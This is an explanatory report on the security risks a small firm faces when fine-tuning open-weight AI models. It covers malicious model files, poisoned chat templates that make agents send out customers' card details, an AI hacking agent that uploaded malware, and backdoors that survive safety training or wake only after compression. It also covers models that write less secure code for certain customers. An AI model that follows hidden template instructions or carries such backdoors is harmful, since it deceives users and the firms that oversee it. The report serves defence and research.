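# Security of fine-tuning at small firms that adapt open-weight AI models

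## How does a small firm fine-tune an open-weight model, and where can it be attacked?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task, such as answering one company's customers. A small firm cannot afford to train a capable model from scratch, but adapting an existing one may need only a single rented machine.

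Small firms get models, adapters (small add-on files of weight changes) and datasets from model hubs, websites where people share them. The best known is Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it reached 13 million users in 2025 and hosted more than two million public models and half a million public datasets, and that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models and adapters. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The site also hosts a very large number of lesser-known copies and variants, many of them uploaded by strangers.

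"Open-weight" also means less access than "open source". Developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative warns that without these, downstream users may be unable to fully audit or secure the model they build on.

### Why firms choose open weights

The alternative is a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers and charges for by the query. Closed models are still slightly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

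These figures describe the largest open models, which a small firm will rarely run. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that leading models now have over a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. Small models are attractive because routine work seldom needs the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists customer service, summarisation and data extraction among the jobs that businesses can give to cheaper systems, and quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, saying that such systems can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, so his figure is best read as an upper bound.

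Firms choose open-weight models for control as well as price. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains the popularity of Chinese models by noting that developers can adapt an open model to their needs and run it on their own machines. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China treats the adoption of Chinese open-weight models as a national security risk, but it also found that American businesses "from Silicon Valley startups to Fortune 500 companies" are adopting them because they are inexpensive, customizable and competitive.

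The companies the committees examined most closely are much bigger than the small firms this report covers. Hard numbers on small firms are scarce, partly because free downloads leave no invoices. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees concluded that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely firms use the models. The lack of a contract also affects security, because a developer has no duty to warn users it has never heard of when something turns out to be wrong with the files.

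### An invented firm and its pipeline

Pennywort, an invented firm with 12 staff, sells booking software to guesthouses. It wants a chat assistant that answers guests' questions the way its support desk does. It has 20,000 past customer-support conversations, a rented Linux server with a GPU (the type of processor that trains and runs AI models), and a private repository (storage that only authorized users can open) on a model hub. One developer does nearly all the work, alongside other duties.

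She first chooses a base model. An 8-billion-parameter model fits the budget, and the hub offers the original developer's version alongside dozens of copies that other users have compressed, retrained or re-uploaded. The names are often nearly identical.

Next she downloads the model. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes. It comes with smaller files that describe the model's structure and how it splits text into pieces, and some repositories also include program code. She can check the download with a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. If her hash matches the one the developer published, she has the same file the developer had. A match doesn't show that the file is harmless, and an attacker who controls the download page can publish a matching hash for a bad file.

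Then she exports the 20,000 conversations, removes names and card numbers as best she can, discards replies that were rude or wrong, and turns the rest into question-and-answer pairs. If that leaves too little data, she may add a public dataset from the hub. Guests wrote roughly half the text in those conversations, so anyone who has opened a support ticket has had a chance to add text to the training set.

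Next, the training program gives the model the question x from each pair and measures the probability the model assigns to each successive piece y_t of the approved answer. It then adjusts the model's weights to raise the total of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_<t is the pieces before y_t. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, requires a lot of hardware because the program must keep several extra values in memory for each weight it changes. Thinking Machines estimates that it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model.

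Pennywort therefore trains an adapter. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the base weights and learns a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Where the base model has a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns):

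W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can take, and the constant α sets the correction's strength. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a widely used model family, lists a width of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a realistic example for calculating the saving. Such a matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the number in the full matrix.

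The share is even smaller across the whole model, because most of the weights are in larger matrices of 4,096 by 14,336, where a rank-16 correction is 0.50% of the matrix's size. Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion numbers in a rank-256 adapter that covered all the layers of the Llama 3.1 8B model. Adapter size grows in proportion to rank, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 90 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model.

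That difference is why a firm like Pennywort can fine-tune a model at all. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the technique, full fine-tuning is infeasible for individuals and small institutes, but LoRA lets one person tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. LoRA also makes the valuable part of the work very easy to copy.

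How well an adapter compares with a full fine-tune depends on the job. Thinking Machines found no difference on small-to-medium datasets, provided the adapter covers all the layers and the settings are right. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which adapters did worse, including an average shortfall of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks on an older model, with wider gaps in code and mathematics. For 20,000 support conversations, an adapter is very probably enough.

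After training, the developer tests the model on a few hundred conversations she held back, comparing its answers with what the support desk actually wrote. She should also check for safety drift, a loss of the model's trained refusals or caution, which can occur without an attacker. In experiments reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that benign training examples alone were enough to weaken the safety training of some models.

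She stores the tuned weights, the output of fine-tuning, in the private repository. Copies remain on the server and probably on her laptop. The server uses an access token, a long password for programs, to fetch the files without her.

The last step is deployment. The server loads the base model with the adapter on top, or she merges the two by permanently adding BA to W, which produces an ordinary full checkpoint that runs as fast as the base model. She connects the model to the chat window on the guesthouses' websites. She also gives it tools, which are functions the model can call to act outside the conversation. These let it look up a booking, change a date or issue a small refund.

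### Where the threats enter, and who is behind them

Five threats bear on this pipeline.

| Threat | Where it enters | What happens | Who could plausibly be behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | Download, when the server opens the file | The file runs an attacker's program on the server | Criminals; a compromised supplier |
| Backdoored weights | Choice of base model | The model behaves normally until an input meets a condition the attacker chose (the trigger) | A compromised supplier; a state; criminals posting a lookalike |
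| Poisoned training data | Data gathering | Harmful examples change what the model learns | Criminals posing as customers or editing a public dataset; an insider who adds unchecked data |
| Compromised adapter | Training or deployment, if the firm loads a stranger's adapter | The adapter adds hidden behaviour to a clean base model | Criminals; a compromised supplier |
| Leak of tuned weights | Storage and deployment | Outsiders copy the model and may learn about the data behind it | A careless insider; criminals |

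Research covers these threats unevenly. Li and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the weights, shared adapters, or the upload page of a hosted fine-tuning service. The last does not concern Pennywort, which trains on its own server. The papers they survey most often assume that the attacker tampers with training data, which reflects what researchers like to study and not necessarily what criminals do. Their survey mostly leaves out conventional supply-chain attacks. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford's cyber security centre, the GCSCC, is a better guide to those. It lists file formats that let an attacker insert code, fake copies of genuine models on public hubs, and model theft.

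Criminals could make money by using Pennywort's rented processors at the firm's expense, or by stealing the passwords on its server and the guests' details in its support log. They don't need to have heard of the firm, because a malicious file on a model hub can compromise anyone who downloads it. Researchers have already found such files on hubs.

A careless insider can do harm without meaning to. An employee in a hurry might set the repository to public, paste the access token into a shared document, or pick the wrong copy of the base model from a list of similar names. At a firm of 12, such carelessness is probably the most likely cause of a leak.

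A compromised supplier is an honest one that somebody else has broken into or impersonated. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, where it passed for a component of PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use to train models. Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC report that it stole data from users' systems. Pennywort's developer installs dozens of packages from that repository and hasn't read the code of any of them.

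A state has little reason to target a seller of guesthouse software, but it could still reach the firm through a base model that thousands of others also use. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The warning comes from politicians who are arguing for an American alternative, and it falls well short of showing that any particular popular model has a backdoor. However, because downloads are concentrated among the leading models, a backdoor in one of them would spread widely.

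A large laboratory faces some of the same attackers, but it trains its own base models, so it knows where the weights came from, and it employs full-time security staff. Its weights are also worth far more to a thief. Pennywort is a less valuable target but has almost no defences. It has no security team and one developer with other duties, and its product consists mostly of other people's files. Its advantage is that its entire pipeline can be described on one page, whereas bigger organisations often struggle to keep track of their suppliers. In a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, including government bodies and firms in finance and defence, Plexal and Oxford's GCSCC found that 78% had only a limited or partial view of their AI supply chain. The sample was tiny, and the respondents were already attending a workshop on the subject.

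The damage can spread beyond the firm. Airbnb's customised open-weight models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS, and another such model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Pennywort's assistant works on a far smaller scale, but it also talks to people who did not choose it, and it can move their bookings and their money. With these tools, a fault that would only be embarrassing in a chat window can cause a wrong refund or a cancelled room. Guests also can't easily find out which model they are dealing with. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. A guest sees the guesthouse's logo on the chat window, and the guesthouse owner knows only that the software came from Pennywort.

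## Can a downloaded model file attack the computer that loads it?

Yes, some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them, and others come with code that the loading software will run if the user allows it. In most of the cases researchers reported in 2026, though, the victim had to do more than load a model, such as change a safety setting, run a script or paste in a command. The worrying exceptions exploited flaws in the loading software itself, so loading the model normally was enough.

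### What comes with the weights

Pennywort's developer gets a configuration file along with the model's weights. Some models also come with Python code, usually because the standard software can't handle their design. Chat models also come with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads and marks which parts came from the user and which from the firm's instructions. The software runs this script before every reply.

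How much of this can cause harm depends partly on the file format.

| Format | Can opening the file run code? | What else can the file carry? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based | Yes, unless the loading software blocks it | Almost anything |
| Safetensors | No | Only the weights and a short description; the template and any code are in separate files |
| GGUF | Not by design, though loading software has had flaws | A chat template, and extra data that the loading software ignores |

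Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can include running a program. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider control of a computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a typical case from March. The repository claimed to hold a version of Qwen2, a popular Chinese model, but its only "weights" were a 10-kilobyte pickle file that connected the victim's machine to the attacker's. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days before Hugging Face removed it.

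Safetensors files store numbers and no instructions. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the safetensors loader also rejects any file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, so there is no room for a hidden program. This protection covers only the weights, so a repository can still hold a harmful script next to a safe safetensors file.

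GGUF puts a model's weights, configuration and chat template into a single file. It is the usual format for quantized models, which are compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and put the format's share of quantized models there at about 90%. Volunteers make most of these files, because the original developers typically publish only full-precision weights. Developers mainly use GGUF to run models, not to train them, so Pennywort's developer is most likely to encounter it when she tries out candidate models on her laptop.

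### Code that the user agrees to run

Most developers load models with Transformers, a free library from Hugging Face. Its trust_remote_code setting, which is off by default, controls whether the library may run Python code supplied with a model. If a developer turns it on for a stranger's model, the stranger's code can run with access to every password and file that the developer's account can reach.

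A criminal campaign that began in September 2026 relied entirely on people allowing its code to run. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Qwen2, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted rented and company servers with GPUs. The code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency at the server owner's expense, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model.

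Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov's report came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built for hacking had made, uploaded and tested malicious model files. On 24 November the agent published a fake version of a Llama model that collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to a repository that JFrog could read. The person directing the agent is unknown.

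Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nine of the repositories were malformed test uploads, two were for storing stolen data, and two were fake models. The first fake model also carried the harmful code in pickle files, but recent versions of PyTorch block that method by default. The agent left pickle files out of the second and relied on the custom-code setting.

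### Flaws that bypassed the setting

For about six months, a flaw in Transformers exposed even developers who had left the setting off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that an entry in a model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run an attacker's code during a normal load, with no warning. Using a safetensors file would not have prevented the attack, because the attack did not involve the weights. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional kernels package installed.

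Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. Pluto Security publicly disclosed the flaw three months later, on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations at that point. Pluto Security blames this on Hugging Face announcing the fix in an inconspicuous line of the release notes.

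Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during those six months. The number of machines at risk was certainly much smaller, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and the optional package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security replies that the package is most common on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable data and passwords. Pennywort rents GPU servers.

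In July, researchers at the security company Zafran published a second group of flaws, this time in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could again run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the model at another, so code that the check missed could still run. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that one of the three flaws is harder to exploit than the others because it requires precise timing and a first-time download.

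Hugging Face had fixed Diffusers on 1 May, well before the publication. Pennywort's text assistant doesn't need that library, but Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged. Mascellino connects these findings with the break-in at Hugging Face the same month, which happened through dataset processing. In Zafran's view, both problems arose because software treated a repository's contents as passive data when some of them could run as code.

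The setting is still worth leaving off because that stops the October campaign and others like it, but the software has failed to enforce it more than once in a year. Firms therefore also have to install software updates promptly, and baseline certificates set deadlines for doing so.

### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template can do harm without running any forbidden code, because it sits between the user and the model and can add text that the user never sees. Without changing the weights, an attacker can edit a good model's template so that it adds an instruction when a chosen trigger appears, then upload the result as another copy of the model.

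Fogel and colleagues tested this attack on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean and a poisoned template, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per combination. With the poisoned template and the trigger, the models were told to give wrong but plausible answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the poisoned template barely changed accuracy. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader who didn't already know the subject would have had no reason to suspect them.

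In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models included it about 90% of the time when it was meant to be visible and 81% of the time when it was meant to be hidden in the answer's formatting. The attack also worked about equally well in all four programs the researchers used to run the models, as expected, because these programs are supposed to follow the template.

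The results for agents matter more to a firm whose assistant can issue refunds. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials where the trigger appeared, the agent sent the customer's full card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials without the trigger, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% of the time with one model and 69% with another. A third, Qwen3-8B, followed it in only 19% of cases, mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of room to reason, rather than because it detected an attack.

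Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages did little to stop the attack, because the template adds its instruction before the agent reads any email or page. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a second set of tests from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic attack, which again needs no retraining.

These experiments measure what happens once the trigger appears. They don't measure how often a real attacker's trigger would come up in Pennywort's chats, though an attacker can choose something that guests often say. Fine-tuning wouldn't remove a malicious template, because it changes the weights and leaves the template alone. The developer could train a polite, accurate assistant, and the template could still make it misbehave when the trigger appears. Models in formats other than GGUF have the same problem,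 since they carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

A poisoned template is far easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a template is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the original developer's published version. They doubt that this would work on a large scale, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every customised template. That objection hardly applies to Pennywort, which uses one model and needs to make the comparison only when its developer downloads a new version.

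### A scan of the whole hub

Until November 2026, the evidence on poisoned templates came from laboratories. On 26 November, Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in GGUF format. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads in total.

The five came from two accounts, and all advertised "uncensored" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Two of them contained a Windows trojan in the model file that could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. The account first uploaded these two with clean templates, then activated the harmful part on 26 November by changing the templates so that the model's output would tell the user to run a command. The other three targeted AI agents that have permission to run commands, and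 instructed them to download a program. Düzgün couldn't recover that program, so nobody knows what it did.

Loading any of the five models did nothing by itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) stresses that a user had to paste the command or an agent had to be able to run it, and that both happen every day. The trojan could have run on a Windows laptop, though not on Pennywort's Linux server, and the developer's laptop probably holds a copy of the firm's access token.

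All five were still online when Düzgün published on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, when the count had risen to 2,807. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed the takedown on 29 November but found a copy of one file, with a matching hash, still available on Ollama, another popular source of models, where it had 173 downloads. A takedown also doesn't remove files that people have already saved.

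### What the hub's own scanners catch

Hugging Face compares uploads with known malware, looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and runs model scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. These checks are useful against old techniques and careless criminals, but the record in 2026 shows that they miss a lot.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned templates, and the scan they documented gave no warnings. They later removed the models. The tools worked as designed, but none was designed to read a template and judge its instructions to the model. The researchers reported the gap to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home, and neither committed to fixing it. In the October campaign, the scanners looked for known malware and risky file formats, and missed ordinary Python code with a harmful purpose. They didn't even flag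 the pickle file in March: each scanner either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue.

The malware scan also has a size limit. Cornelißen cites Hugging Face's documentation as saying that it covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 4 gigabytes, so the scan would skip it. When a model's page shows no warning, the file may not have been scanned at all.

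### How to read the counts

Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, and that figure is a minimum. Düzgün examined 572,184 chat templates, and his published tool looks for suspicious templates and unread data in GGUF files. It isn't designed to find harmful Python code of the kind that the October fakes used. Fogel and colleagues warn that a careful attacker could also disguise a template to get past a scanner that searches for familiar patterns. A scan made on one day also misses repositories that have already been taken down, such as the AI agent's, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

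A scan of models also misses everything else on the site. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported in December that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, small web apps hosted on the site, to promote fake computer game cheats. At least one installer stole data from Windows computers. These pages weren't aimed at AI developers, but they show how easily criminals can publish there in bulk.

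Download counts, by contrast, overstate the number of people affected. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 "victims" in his headline, but correctly says in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and many who download it never use it. Most people who downloaded one of the two models with the trojan may have got a version whose template was still clean.

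Attackers can also fake a model's popularity, so it is poor evidence that the model is safe. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported finding an imitation of a genuine OpenAI model that had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). HiddenLayer considered the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that looked machine-generated. Pluto Security cites the 244,000 downloads as proof of how far a clumsy attack can spread, but HiddenLayer's reading is better supported. Nothing happened to users of the imitation until they ran a script. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

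Nobody has published a reliable count of infected machines for any of these campaigns. The most concrete sign of damage is from October. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and it watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later. The proven harm is therefore small, but uploading a fake costs almost nothing, and the November agent shows that the labour can be automated.

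A firm's risk depends much more on whose copy it downloads than on the hub-wide average. Every malicious upload described here came from an unfamiliar account. A developer who downloaded the safetensors version from the model's original publisher and left the custom-code setting off would have avoided all of them. She would still have depended on the publisher to keep attackers out of its account. For the six months before March 2026, an attacker who got in could have taken over her server by altering a single configuration file.

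## Can a model's weights hide harmful behaviour that survives fine-tuning?

A model can be unsafe to use even if its file is safe to open. Researchers have repeatedly built models that do well on ordinary tests but misbehave when a trigger appears. Later fine-tuning often weakens such a backdoor, but a firm can't rely on fine-tuning to remove it. All the proven cases come from laboratories, and there appears to be no public record of a backdoor in a checkpoint's weights harming a firm.

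### Why a malware scanner can't see a backdoor

A backdoored model uses the same billions of weights to produce both its ordinary answers and the attacker's. The trigger for the attacker's answers can be a strange word, but Li and colleagues list other forms that researchers have tried, including long text templates, topics and changes of language.

Malware scanners check files for executable code, and a safetensors checkpoint contains none. The hub's scanners can therefore work correctly and still pass a checkpoint with a backdoor in its weights.

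Ordinary testing isn't much help either. Pennywort's developer checks her model on a few hundred old conversations, which probably don't include the trigger. She can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives 10 billion ordered pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two pieces.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write either secure or deliberately flawed code depending on the year given in the prompt. They then tried to remove this backdoor with three kinds of safety training: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour), and adversarial training (which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them). The backdoors survived and were most persistent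 in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Those researchers were trying to make a model safer. A small firm instead trains a model on its own business data, and it might hope that this training also overwrites the backdoor.

### Does the firm's own training remove it?

Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, because models tend to forget some of what they learned earlier as they learn new things. But training only rewards good answers to the examples in the dataset. If the trigger never appears in Pennywort's 20,000 conversations, nothing in the training directly discourages the attacker's answer, so any weakening is a side effect. An adapter also leaves the base weights W unchanged, so the correction BA may counteract a backdoor in W but can't delete it.

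Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who could alter the model only before its release and didn't know what users would train it on. They then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, followed by quite different tasks. Established types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

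The researchers then designed a backdoor to survive further training by making the attacker's training resemble ordinary training closely enough that the ordinary training reinforced the backdoor. It kept more than 99% of its effectiveness on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In one comparison, a round of clean training cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70% but left the durable one at 100%. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting its earlier skills, such as mixing old examples into the new training data, tended to preserve the backdoor too.

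Even a weakened backdoor can be useful to an attacker. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions a firm gives its assistant, when the trigger appears. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The tuned model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so a firm that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

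Cui and colleagues used full fine-tuning and variants of it, whereas Pennywort trains an adapter. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) covers adapters and describes an attack that lets the publisher of the base model later get the tuned model to reproduce the firm's training data. The attack still worked when the firm trained a LoRA adapter on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Compressing the tuned model to 8 bits per weight made little difference, and by some measures the attacker recovered slightly more. Additional safety training didn't stop the attack either. Pennywort's training data is its customers' support history, and anyone can question its assistant through the chat window.

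Results vary a good deal between attacks and models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of agents that write software, concluded that how an attacker trains a backdoor affects how well it survives later, harmless training. Li and colleagues found that some older attacks, which edit a few weights directly, were much less effective on modern open-weight models. A firm that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, or which kind, can't tell how much its own training has helped.

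### Backdoors that wait for compression

Firms often change how a model runs after testing it. They may compress the weights to fit the model on a cheaper machine, or switch to software that does the same calculations faster. Both changes slightly alter the arithmetic, though neither is supposed to affect the answers much.

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real models use far more digits, but they perform billions of such operations, and faster software may reorder them.

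Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, showed that an attacker can make a backdoor depend on these tiny differences. The backdoor stays dormant unless the input contains the trigger and the model is running in its faster or compressed form. The attacker changes only the weights and needs no access to the firm's software. A firm that tests the downloaded model before speeding it up or compressing it would usually see normal answers, even if the tests happened to include the trigger.

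The researchers tried this on seven open-weight models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The average success rate was 95.4% with 8-bit compression, 85.1% with a compiler that rewrites the model's calculations for speed, and 61.7% with a method that records and replays instructions to the GPU. When they moved models prepared for the compiler to vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, the average fell to 55.3%, and some models largely lost the behaviour. The attack therefore works much better when the attacker correctly guesses how the victim will run the model.

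*Trusted Weights* also contains the best evidence for the firm's hope that fine-tuning will remove hidden harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues retrained the later layers of each compromised model on a small, trusted dataset, and the average attack success rate under the compiler fell from about 85% to 0.6%. No model stayed above 2%. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the average only to 47.1%, and running the model at higher numerical precision left it at 77.1%.

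That is a much better result than Cui and colleagues got, mainly because the two attacks had different purposes. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to escape inspection and made no special effort to help it survive retraining. The repair also concentrated on the part of the model where the backdoor operated. Their tasks were simple too, with only two possible answers, such as whether a treatment is safe. An adapter trained on guesthouse conversations might work as well, but nobody has shown this.

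*AGENTQ* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, which firms routinely compress to run on their own machines. Its backdoor never activated at full precision, only after compression. If the developer tests the original checkpoint but deploys a compressed version, she can therefore miss such a backdoor. She can reduce this risk with little extra work by testing the exact version that guests will use, with the same software and settings.

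### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger, so the success rates don't measure how many models on public hubs have backdoors.

The lack of a documented victim is only mildly reassuring. If a backdoor made Pennywort's assistant issue a wrong refund, the developer would probably blame an ordinary model error, and she would have no malicious script to find afterwards. But criminals also have easier options. A fake repository with a password-stealing program takes minutes to upload and works as soon as somebody runs it. A backdoor in the weights takes training and testing, and the attacker then has to wait for a firm to deploy the model somewhere worth attacking. A seller of booking software is more likely to face a malicious file. A backdoor better suits a patient attacker with a widely used model,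 which is why most of the public argument is about China.

### The dispute over Chinese models

A small firm that fine-tunes a model today is quite likely to start with a Chinese one. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, cites research finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models have a Chinese base.

In their November 2026 report, the two US House chairmen treat this as a danger in itself. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". It compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress set aside $5 billion to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and its rival ZTE, and the committee says that models will be harder to trace.

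Much of the report's evidence is about things other than backdoors. The report describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The banks' own models were not the problem. The report also draws on a September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), whose summary accuses Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the lawmakers also relied on classified briefings, so the public can't judge all of their evidence.

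The most troubling public tests concern code. Luria, who works for Hirundo, a company that modifies models to remove unwanted behaviour, summarises two earlier sets. The security company CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 normally produced, but in 27.2% when the request mentioned Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested produced less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer.

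Hirundo then asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same small web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name, and ran ready-made attacks against the finished services. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the services written for a US defence contractor, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the services for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. Telling the model to write secure code didn't remove the American contractor's disadvantage.

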